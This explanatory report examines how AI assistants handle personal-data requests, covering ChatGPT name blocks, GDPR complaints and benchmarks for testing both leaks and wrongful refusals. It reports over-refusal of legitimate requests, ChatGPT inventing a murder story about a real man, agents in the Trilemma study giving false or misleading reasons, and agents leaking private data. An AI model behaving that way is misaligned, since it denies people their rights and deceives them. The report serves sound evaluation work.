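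OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It added that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, as Mind Matters reports. It wouldn't comment on whether a request to be forgotten was involved. This was a refusal to confirm or deny, but the block had already singled out the name. Because OpenAI called only the Mayer block a mistake, readers could infer that it had blocked the other five names on purpose.

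When a user asked ChatGPT why it hadn't been able to write the name, it suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". This was probably a guess at the reason for the block, much as a lender's chat assistant might invent reasons for a credit decision that another program made.

### Hiding the output instead of answering the request

Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy and security researcher, asked ChatGPT for his own biography in 2023. It gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with articles he hadn't written. On 27 March he emailed OpenAI to ask for all the information it had about him, including any external data it had used. He also asked it to correct the details of the paper.

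Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski (2023), sets out OpenAI's replies in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*. OpenAI first told Olejnik that it had dealt with his request by blocking ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information", but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name if he wanted. It attached a document headed as a response to an access request. Olejnik asked in reply what categories of data OpenAI processed, where it got the data and who received it. OpenAI's last reply, on 7 June, gave general information about how the models worked and where their data came from.

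Olejnik had also asked about the logic behind any automated processing. OpenAI answered that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply, because a person always types the prompt. That is a weak argument, since the person who types a question about somebody doesn't control how the answer is worked out. A better argument would have been that writing a biography isn't normally a decision about anyone.

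Blocking his name met neither of his requests. Olejnik calls it "an obvious misunderstanding" in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*. He had asked what data OpenAI held about him, and OpenAI offered to stop ChatGPT from showing it to anyone. The lender would be doing the same if it answered Maria's access request by telling its assistant never to mention her. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to confirm that it was processing his data, in a passage Greenberg quotes in *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over Potential ChatGPT GDPR Violations*. A block could also harm a researcher's career, because people who use ChatGPT to look for experts in his field wouldn't find him.

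Olejnik's question about who received his data is hard to answer in full. He points out that the recipients include OpenAI's suppliers and everyone who has asked ChatGPT about him. A complete list would reveal what other users had typed, so OpenAI would have to withhold some of it to protect them. It could still have told him that ChatGPT's users were a category of recipient.

In 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI about a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts. If the block covers every prompt containing the person's name, it removes all correct answers about them along with the wrong date.

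The next complaint concerned a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but it gave his home town and number of sons correctly, and the age gap between the sons was close to the real one.

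Holmen complained to OpenAI and got what noyb (2025) calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong about real people, and noyb treats that warning as an admission that the company can't comply. Noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the story and adjust the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it also suggests a fine.

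By then ChatGPT could search the web, and heise online reports that it no longer told the story when asked about Holmen. Search probably helps people like him most, because without it the model has almost no information about them. But the original conversation still exists, and Holmen can't infer from a correct answer today what the model would write without a search.

An access request might not have uncovered the story either. The story probably wasn't stored, because the model generated it when Holmen asked. OpenAI could have truthfully told him that it had no file calling him a murderer, even while ChatGPT was producing that claim for anyone who asked about him. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT presented the story as fact. A useful answer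 to Holmen would therefore have covered both what OpenAI had stored and what the model tends to write about him, which is close to the French regulator's approach.

Blocking a person's name is reasonable as an emergency measure, provided the person agrees to it and the company still answers the access request. OpenAI can do it quickly, and it stops a false accusation from spreading while engineers look for something better. noyb itself asked the regulator to restrict the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation, and a name block might be the easiest way to obey such an order.

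### What a removal request can reach

Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because the service processed inaccurate data. Gawronski notes that the authority lifted the block after OpenAI made some privacy improvements. One of them let people have inaccurate information erased, although OpenAI maintained that it couldn't correct the information.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) summarized its privacy measures at each stage of building and running a model. Before training, it leaves out websites known for collecting personal data and uses a tool called Privacy Filter to mask many of the remaining personal details. It then trains its models to refuse requests for private information about people, as its Model Spec requires. Users can also ask OpenAI to remove "verifiable personal data from model outputs".

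These measures should give Maria decent protection if her former partner asks ChatGPT about her. They are less useful if she wants to find out what he could learn from it. To request a removal, she has to know what there is to remove. If she asks ChatGPT and it refuses, she can't tell whether it has her address or no information about her at all, so the refusals that protect her also make it harder for her to use the removal process.

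A removal also applies to outputs, so the model may still contain the information afterwards. OpenAI says it doesn't index training text by person or link it to anyone's identity. This is generally good for privacy, but it means staff have no entry under Maria's name to look up when she asks.

After checking Maria Lopez's identity, OpenAI could run the kind of test prompts the CNIL recommends, without the usual refusals, and send her the results privately so she could decide what she wanted removed. Someone would need to check the results first, because they might include facts about other people with the same name.

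### Waiting for the regulators

Poland's data protection office confirmed in 2023 that it was investigating Olejnik's complaint, according to Silicon UK's *Poland Probes OpenAI Over Data Protection Worries*. Newman (2025) reported on 20 May in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* that the office's president expected to rule soon. By then almost 26 months had passed since Olejnik made his request, which normally must be answered within one month.

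Both Olejnik and Holmen tried to keep their complaints out of Ireland. Under EU rules, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI's European office is in Dublin. noyb argued that this office couldn't be in charge of ChatGPT because LinkedIn showed only 22 employees there, most in sales or customer support. It also accused OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish regulator.

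Despite the argument for keeping Holmen's case in Norway, the Irish regulator had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025, when noyb heard from it. In November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb's case page still listed the case as pending.

A slow decision makes blocking more attractive to a company, because a block quickly hides the most visible harm. The person may then wait years to find out whether the company also owed them a proper answer.

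### Silence in public, disclosure after proof

Have I Been Pwned, a website run by the security researcher Troy Hunt, tells people whether their email address appears in stolen data. Anyone can enter any address. For most breaches this does little harm, since a stranger learns only that its owner had an account with a shop or a software company. But in 2015 hackers stole the customer list of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. If Hunt had added the list to the ordinary search, people could have used it to check on their spouses.

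Hunt instead classed it as a "sensitive" breach, a category that works as follows:

1. Someone enters an email address in the public search. The results leave out all sensitive breaches, whoever is asking.
2. To see those as well, the person asks the site to verify the address, and it emails a link there.
3. Whoever opens the link sees every breach that includes the address.

| Where the address appears | What the public search shows | What the verified owner sees |
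|---|---|---|
| In no breach | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Only in a sensitive breach | Nothing found | The sensitive breach |
| Only in an ordinary breach | The ordinary breach | The ordinary breach |
| In both kinds | The ordinary breach | Both |

A suspicious husband who searches for his wife's email address gets the same result whether or not she was an Ashley Madison customer. She can get the full answer in a few minutes without giving the site her passport. Hunt decides which breaches are sensitive by considering what membership would reveal, so the rule doesn't depend on whose addresses are in them.

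The weak point is that "nothing found" is misleading when an address appears only in a sensitive breach. The results page has to tell everyone that the search leaves some breaches out. For years the page did this with a short note about subscribing to search the sensitive ones.

Opening the link proves only that somebody can read the inbox. The answer can also mislead the person who gets it. Ashley Madison didn't verify the email addresses people signed up with, so some addresses on its list belonged to people who had never joined.

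People can also hide their address from the public search and still look themselves up after verifying it. Turley had no such option with ChatGPT. It would be harder for OpenAI to provide one, because Have I Been Pwned searches for the same email address that the person verifies. Someone who controls an email address is usually entitled to know about it, but an account in the name of David Mayer doesn't show which David Mayer a sentence is about.

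Ashley Madison's own password-reset page had revealed who its members were, a mistake that Hunt avoided. The page displayed the same message for every address, saying that an email would follow if the address was in the database. But Hunt noticed that the rest of the page looked different when the address belonged to a member, so anyone could have identified customers before the hackers stole anything.

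### Logging in before the conversation

Some banks avoid most of the problem by putting the assistant behind a login. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, runs inside the bank's mobile app, so customers have signed in before they ask about a balance or a payment. Erica can answer without sending them to another channel.

This design doesn't help people who can't log in. Banks often publish how many times customers have used their assistants, but those totals leave out people who never reached the chat and count wrongful refusals as uses. To find out how many people its login shuts out, a bank would have to look at failed logins, abandoned account recoveries and complaints.

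A login also makes the bank rely on the software that keeps customers' data apart. ChatGPT requires a login to see past conversations, but on 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took the service offline and later found that the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses, last four digits of card numbers and other payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. More careful refusals wouldn't have prevented this, because the software was returning other people's data as if it were the user's own.

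An assistant that answers personal questions only after login is no safer than the service's password reset process, as the Instagram takeovers showed.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the airline didn't give such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, and Air Canada turned down his claim.

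A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

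The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a fare instead of personal data. Its reasoning would still help Maria if a lender's assistant told her, "You can't get a copy of your file," and she missed a deadline as a result. The lender could point to its privacy notice, which explains how to request a copy, but Air Canada lost even though its web page gave the correct information.

A flat refusal, by contrast, doesn't give Maria a false statement to rely on. A company that worries only about cases like Moffatt's might therefore make its assistant say less, which would cause more wrongful refusals. The risk of breaching data protection law discourages such refusals, but as the ChatGPT complaints show, it can take years to have any effect.

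Warnings about accuracy can also protect a developer. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement when a journalist asked it about a lawsuit. The journalist hadn't believed the story, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong.

noyb cites the same kind of warning against OpenAI in Holmen's case. The two positions are compatible, because defamation depends largely on what a reader would reasonably believe, while the GDPR's accuracy rule is about whether the data is correct. The warnings would be a poor defence for a lender whose assistant wrongly told Maria that it held nothing about her. She can't check that answer anywhere except with the lender.

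## How to test an assistant for both failures

A test that counts only leaks gives a perfect score to an assistant that refuses every request. A lender using this test would find no failures, even if its assistant refused to tell Maria what information the lender holds about her.

Counting only leaks can also misrank models. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models write emails and messages for a user and measured how often these revealed private information. A small model called Zephyr leaked in 24% of cases and GPT-4 in 26%, which made Zephyr look slightly safer. But Zephyr often did the task badly. Among the cases where the model did the task acceptably, Zephyr leaked in 33% and GPT-4 in 27%.

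### Five measures to report together

| Measure | What to count | Assistant that refuses everyone | Assistant that answers everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False disclosure rate | Requests from people who aren't entitled that get protected information, including whether a record exists | 0% | 100% |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Requests from entitled people that get neither the information nor a working route to it | 100% | 0% |
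| Observer's accuracy | How often somebody who sees only the reply can guess whether there is a record | 50% (chance) | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Replies with no false or misleading statement | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |
| Completion | Redirected people who get the full answer, and how long it takes | Nobody is redirected | Nobody is redirected |

To measure the observer's accuracy, the lender can collect replies to unverified askers, half about people with a record and half about people without. A simple classifier learns from some of the replies and guesses which of the others are about people with a record, using the wording, the length, the response time and anything else a user can see. With 400 guesses, chance alone can move the result by five points, so a score of 53% is weak evidence that the observer can tell the two groups apart. But small advantages matter, because an observer who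 is right 55% of the time from one reply would be right about 84% of the time by taking the majority verdict on 101 independent replies.

Truthfulness needs its own measure because an assistant can protect a secret by lying. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents shared out tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees had told friends in confidence that they wouldn't work with a colleague who had harassed them, and the other agents kept asking for their reasons. Of 140 agents acting for these employees, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed their employee was well suited to a different task, although she had privately admitted being unprepared for it.

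The agents in that test had a moderate instruction to protect confidences, and 29% revealed the real reason. The share was 71% with no such instruction and 1% with a strong one. A lender that measured only disclosure would conclude that the strong instruction had solved the problem, and would miss how many of its agents were making things up.

Taraz and colleagues checked each statement against the messages the agent had read. They also counted true statements that replaced the real reason with another. The lender needs a similar category for replies like "There are no active applications under that name", which would pass a simple fact check.

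To measure completion, the lender should start timing when the person first asks in the chat. If timing starts when they submit a form, the lender leaves out everyone who never found the form. The total should include people who are still waiting or who gave up. The lender can then report the median time and the share who got an answer within the legal deadline.

### A matched test

The lender can invent a customer and make two copies of a test database that are identical except that one includes a declined application from this customer. It then sends the same messages to an assistant connected to each copy. If the asker is unverified, any consistent difference between the two sets of replies is a leak.

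| Who asks | Correct result with a record | Correct result without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Verified data subject | The data, the recorded reasons or a review, depending on the request | A clear answer that the lender holds nothing |
| Data subject who isn't yet verified | The standard redirect, then the same as above after the identity check | The same redirect, then the same as above after the check |
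| Impostor | The standard redirect, then failure at the identity check | The same |
| Representative | A request for proof of authority, then whatever that authority covers | The same request, then an answer that the lender holds nothing |

Each of the four askers should request access, request an explanation, contest a decision and ask a general question. Repeating this with both databases gives 32 combinations. The general question should get the same full answer every time.

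The unverified data subject and the impostor should get different results only at the identity check, so the test has to continue through that check. A team that reviews only the chat can't tell whether the redirect works or leads to a broken form.

Some odd-looking combinations do happen in practice. A verified person might contest a decision that the lender never made, perhaps because she has confused two lenders or someone applied in her name. She needs to hear that there is nothing on file, and an assistant that keeps offering her the redirect has failed her. Some representatives should have valid authority, and others should have authority that is forged, out of date or limited to another matter.

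The wording of the test requests should vary too. Few people write "I wish to make a subject access request", and an assistant that recognises only that phrase will miss requests such as "what have you got on me?" The invented customers should have a mix of common names, rare names and names shared with celebrities, since a model may refuse requests involving some of these names for reasons unrelated to any record.

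### Several turns, timing and tool calls

Single-message tests overstate how reliably an assistant refuses sensitive requests. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) told agents to decline requests for sensitive business data. GPT-4o mini refused 63% of these requests when each came as a single message, but only 48% in longer conversations. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction becomes less prominent as the conversation gets longer.

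The lender should write some test conversations that imitate attackers and some that imitate genuine customers. An attacker repeats the question, changes the wording, narrows the possibilities, demands a yes or no, and claims a manager approved the request. A genuine customer misunderstands the first reply, gets annoyed, or gives up after two messages. The lender should run both sets against both copies of the database.

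Replies can differ in ways their text doesn't show, so the test should also record how long each one takes. It should compare the whole spread of times, since two averages can match even when one group has a few very slow replies. It should also save the assistant's tool calls and mark a failure if the assistant searched customer records before the identity check, even if its reply revealed nothing.

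A checker can't test for both failures by looking at one action at a time. *PolicyGuide* (2026) breaks the rules of a simulated online shop into 28 requirements, including one to verify the customer and one to refuse requests about anyone else. All 28 depend on what the customer said or what the agent looked up earlier, so none can be checked from the details of a single tool call.

Voice assistants need the same checks. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test built around a utility company's billing line, callers give an account number, a full name and one more detail. If any of these is wrong, the verification tool reports how many attempts are left but not which detail failed. The agent's instructions also forbid it to guess which one failed, because the tool can't stop a model from inventing a hint such as "the postcode doesn't match".

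After three failed verification attempts, the caller can't make another attempt but can still reach a human. A lender that copies this rule should test whether the lockout lasts beyond the call. If it does, Maria's former partner could lock her out by deliberately failing three times.

### What a clean test proves

If an assistant has probability *p* of leaking in each independent trial, the probability of no leaks in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. For a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Seeing no leaks in 300 trials therefore just rules out, at 95% confidence, a leak rate above about 1%. It can't rule out 0.9%, which would produce no leaks in nearly 7% of such tests. At that rate, the script with 10,000 names would get about 90 disclosures.

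As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. The lender would need about 3,000 trials with no leaks to lower that limit to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. If it saw one leak in 300 trials, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

These limits apply to each kind of request separately. If the lender spreads 300 trials over the 32 combinations, each gets only about nine, and after nine trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 28%. The lender should put most of its trials where a failure would do the most damage.

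The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of one prompt usually aren't. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, ran 12 AI agents five times on each of 936 office tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked private information on 32.5% of the tasks in the first run and on 46.0% in at least one of the five. If the risk had been an independent 32.5% for every task on every run, the second figure would have been about 86%. So the agent probably leaks nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The lender therefore learns less from running 60 different conversations five times each than from running 300 different ones. Repeats are still useful, though, because they found leaks that the first run missed.

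Even 300 independent trials cover only the kinds of attack the lender thought of. A real attacker who finds an attack that works will use it again.

When leaks are rare, scoring errors can outnumber them. Many tests use a second language model as a judge, and the one in Shao and colleagues' study agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time about whether a message leaked something. Suppose a judge errs 8% of the time in both directions, and 10 of 1,000 replies contain a leak. It would flag about nine of the real leaks and 79 harmless replies. People therefore need to check the replies the judge flags and a sample of those it passes. Unusual invented values make this easier. If the test customer's income is £41,273, a text search can find that number in a reply. A fixed refusal is easiest to score because a program only has to check that the wording hasn't changed.

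### Privacy benchmarks

Several research groups have published tests based on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is right or wrong depending on the setting it came from and who receives it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which people expect to go to a doctor but not to a loan officer.

In Shao and colleagues' test, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of questions about whether sharing certain information was acceptable, but it leaked such information in 26% of cases when it had to write the message itself. Asking the lender's assistant whether it would reveal a customer's record is therefore a much less reliable test than trying to get it to reveal one.

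*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models a long list of facts about an invented person and asked them to write to recipients such as a doctor or a financial adviser. It measured the share of unsuitable facts each model revealed at least once in five attempts, and the share of necessary facts it included. GPT-4o revealed 15% of the unsuitable facts but included only 44% of the necessary ones. Qwen-3 32B revealed 69% and included 58%. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing. *Loose Lips* extends this test to conversations to study how the number of turns, the prompt and the model affect leakage.

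*AgentCIScope* has the most current results. In a single run, leakage ranged from 32.5% for Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software, and every agent completed more than 93% of its tasks. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents leak in ordinary use.

The comparisons between agents are more useful to a lender. Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different agent software, so the lender should test the whole system it plans to deploy, not just the model. The agents also protected obvious secrets much better than ordinary details, leaking on average 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences. An assistant might guard Maria's account number and still mention that she asked for a callback about her declined application.

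*CI-Work* (2026), which tests agents in company scenarios, also scores whether they pass on the information a task needs. Models that passed on more of this information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation (0.40).

These benchmarks treat withholding needed information as a fault, but their agents mostly write to other people on a user's behalf. None of the benchmarks includes a user who asks for their own record and has to prove who they are, so an assistant could do well on all of them and still refuse every request Maria made.

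### Customer-service benchmarks

Tests of customer-service agents come closer to Maria's situation. The best known is τ-bench, which includes requesters who are entitled to what they ask for. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives τ-bench's rules for a simulated shop. The agent must identify each customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before helping with that customer's own orders, and must refuse requests about anyone else. But Maria's former partner knows her name and zip code, so an agent could follow these rules and still give him her details.

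*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a simulated bank with 698 documents of policies and product information, including procedures for verifying identity. When the test came out in March 2026, the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no system completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now lists Qwen3.8 Max as the top scorer on the banking tasks, at 51.3%.

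Shi and colleagues judge an agent's success by the final state of the bank's database. This catches an agent that wrongly refuses to replace a lost card. It would miss one that reveals a customer's details in conversation but does everything else correctly, because talking doesn't change the database.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) checks the conversation as well. Its agent answers calls about bank cards and must not read out any account information until the caller's details match. If they don't match, it gives the caller a published number to ring. The 100 scenarios include cooperative callers and people trying to get past the check, so the test can detect both kinds of failure.

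In the confidentiality part of *CRMArena-Pro*, by contrast, refusing is always the right answer. The questions ask for other customers' details, internal figures or confidential company rules. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. Telling the models to protect confidential data raised the refusal rate to as much as 63%, but often made them worse at their normal work. In long conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on ordinary customer tasks fell from 26% to 15%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

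The confidential rules in that test include detailed criteria for deciding which potential customers to pursue. A lender that adapted the test might add its lending criteria to those rules, and would then reward its assistant for refusing to explain how the lender makes decisions.

For the same reason, it is risky to grade an assistant only against company policy. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a case in which a customer has passed the identity check and her file contains a "critical" risk level, a watchlist flag and notes about past refunds. Under the refund policy, the agent must not share any of these with her. That may be sensible in a chat about a refund, but if she asked for a copy of her data, she might be entitled to the notes. A test based only on the policy would still score the refusal as a success, so someone who knows the law should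 write the expected answers.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has scoring rules that a lender could reuse. They allow an agent to give customers their own details, but count it as a violation if the agent opens an account after hearing only a name.

| Test | Includes someone entitled to their own record? | Main gap for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyLens*, *CIMemories*, *AgentCIScope* | No | Nobody has to prove who they are |
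| τ-bench shop and bank tasks | Yes | Weak identity checks in the shop; the bank test scores only the database |
| *VAmoS Bench* | Yes | Covers bank cards, not access requests or explanations |
| Confidentiality part of *CRMArena-Pro* | No | Refusing is always correct |

All of them score what an agent says or does during a task, so none could detect a request form that nobody at the lender reads.

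### Tests for refusing too much

Other researchers test whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Two well-known tests are XSTest, with 250 prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that the OR-Bench study compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal, so models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. In both tests a prompt is harmless whoever sends it, but a question about Maria's loan is harmless only if Maria, or someone acting with her authority, is asking. These tests therefore can't measure wrongful refusal by the lender.

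Pattison and colleagues looked at requests to break rules that don't deserve obedience. Their 1,290 invented cases include rules from creditors and automated systems, and rules that are unfair because they are secret or allow no appeal. They tested 18 model versions from seven families. In 19,430 evaluations involving unjustified rules, the models gave usable help 24.6% of the time. In cases that needed no dangerous knowledge, the models still refused 59.6% of the time.

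The researchers count a reply as deflection if it offers sympathy, general information or a legal channel without helping the user break the rule, so the 75% figure shouldn't be read as a wrongful refusal rate. Suppose the lender has told Maria that customers can't see their files, and she asks how to trick its staff into reading hers out. The best reply is probably to tell her that she has a legal right to a copy and explain how to request it. The researchers would count that reply as deflection, even though it gets her the file.

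The researchers also made sure that users asked for help evading a rule, not for help with a complaint or a lawyer. We can therefore learn little from the results about how often models help people use their rights. A lender could use the same method but count deflections that name a working route separately from those that leave the user stuck.

The study's comparison with fair rules is also worth copying. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to evade unjustified rules, far more than any other model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones, compared with 4.2% for all models together. Without that comparison, Grok 4 would have looked like the best judge of which rules deserve to be broken, when it was mostly more willing to help.

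### Whether newer refusals are less uniform

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. Three older models mostly refused without giving a reason, often in stock phrases, and GPT-4o did so in 92% of its refusals. Most newer models explained why the request was wrong. Across all the models, 39% of refusals included some alternative help. The style also varied with the subject, and refusals were more sympathetic to people who mentioned self-harm.

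This could make uniform refusals harder to achieve, but an assistant can phrase its refusal in 50 different ways without revealing anything, as long as each is equally common whether or not there is a record. The risk is that when a model writes freely, the contents of the file may affect its wording. "I'm sorry, I know this must be disappointing" would be kind to say to Maria, and it would reveal to her former partner that the lender had turned her down.

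Variety also requires more testing. The lender can check a fixed reply with one comparison, but it needs a large sample to show that 50 phrasings are equally common in both databases.

The older style also had a drawback, because a bare refusal doesn't tell Maria where to go. Explanations based on ethics could be worse for her, since a lecture about respecting other people's financial privacy implies that she is snooping. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals gave the harm or wrongness of the request as the reason, but they tested harmful requests, not questions about records, so a lender would have to check whether its own assistant does this. The lender can avoid both problems by having software send its standard redirect word for word.

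### Tests in the field

A laboratory test can't show whether the post room forwards letters or whether staff answer the phone. To check this, the lender can recruit mystery requesters, who have real records with it and agree to ask for them as ordinary customers would. The group should include rejected applicants with no account, people without a passport, people who have moved house, and representatives. Staff who handle requests shouldn't know who the mystery requesters are.

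Each mystery requester records what the lender asks for at every step, because a route can fail by demanding too much information. In a field test of Californian data brokers, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* found that five asked for unusual details, including marital status, recently visited locations and a grocery store frequent-shopper number. Another 23 asked for more information after the requester's first email.

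Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 40 of 50 mystery requesters get a full answer on time, the measured completion rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A sample of 50 is still large enough to detect a badly broken channel.

The lender can also hire people to impersonate customers who have consented in writing. The published impersonation experiments used this method and found failures that the organisations would have recorded as completed requests.

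Complaints are easy to collect but give a skewed picture. They leave out people who believed a false "we hold nothing" and victims of a false disclosure who never found out. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the assistant has improved, or that it is causing more people to give up. Complaints are most useful as leads, because staff can trace each one to the original chat and look for similar chats.

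Audits should sample completed requests, refused requests, and chats that nobody logged as requests. For a completed request, the auditor checks that the right person received the data, that the search covered chat logs as well as the loan database, and that someone recorded a reason for withholding each item. In the chats, the auditor looks for people who asked about their own data.

Call centres already test for one of the two failures, revealing too much. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a sample audit question on whether an agent revealed details such as a date of birth before the caller supplied them. An auditor who asks only that question will train staff to say less, so the audit also needs a question such as "Did a caller who asked for their own data leave with a working way to get it?"

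### Setting the thresholds

The acceptable rate for each error depends on how much harm the error does and how often the situation arises. Suppose a lender and an addiction clinic each get 10,000 requests a month, 100 of them from impostors, as in the earlier identity-check example. Each organization counts a wrongful refusal as one unit of harm and will accept up to 200 units a month from each kind of error. The weights below are invented.

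| | Lender | Addiction clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of one false disclosure | 100 units | 5,000 units |
| Most false disclosures it can accept a month | 2 | 0.04, or about one every two years |
| Highest acceptable false disclosure rate | 2% | 0.04% |
| Clean trials needed to support that rate | 149 | About 7,500 |
| Highest acceptable wrongful refusal rate | 2% | 2% |

The clinic needs about 50 times as many trials because it can tolerate so few disclosures. If it can't run 7,500, it should rely less on testing and more on software that blocks the assistant from opening patient files until the identity check is complete. The clinic can check directly that the block works.

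Choosing the weights is a judgement about other people's interests, and the lender isn't neutral. A false disclosure can put it in the newspapers, while a wrongful refusal often saves it work. The lender should fix the weights before it sees any results, and ask people who have needed their records and people who have been impersonated how each error harmed them.

The average wrongful refusal rate can also be acceptable when one group gets no answers. Suppose 150 of the lender's 9,900 genuine requesters have no online account, and the assistant sends all of them to a login page they can't use. If everyone else gets an answer, the wrongful refusal rate is 1.5%, within the 2% limit. The lender should apply the limit to each group separately, and fail the assistant if any group has no way to get an answer, whatever the average.
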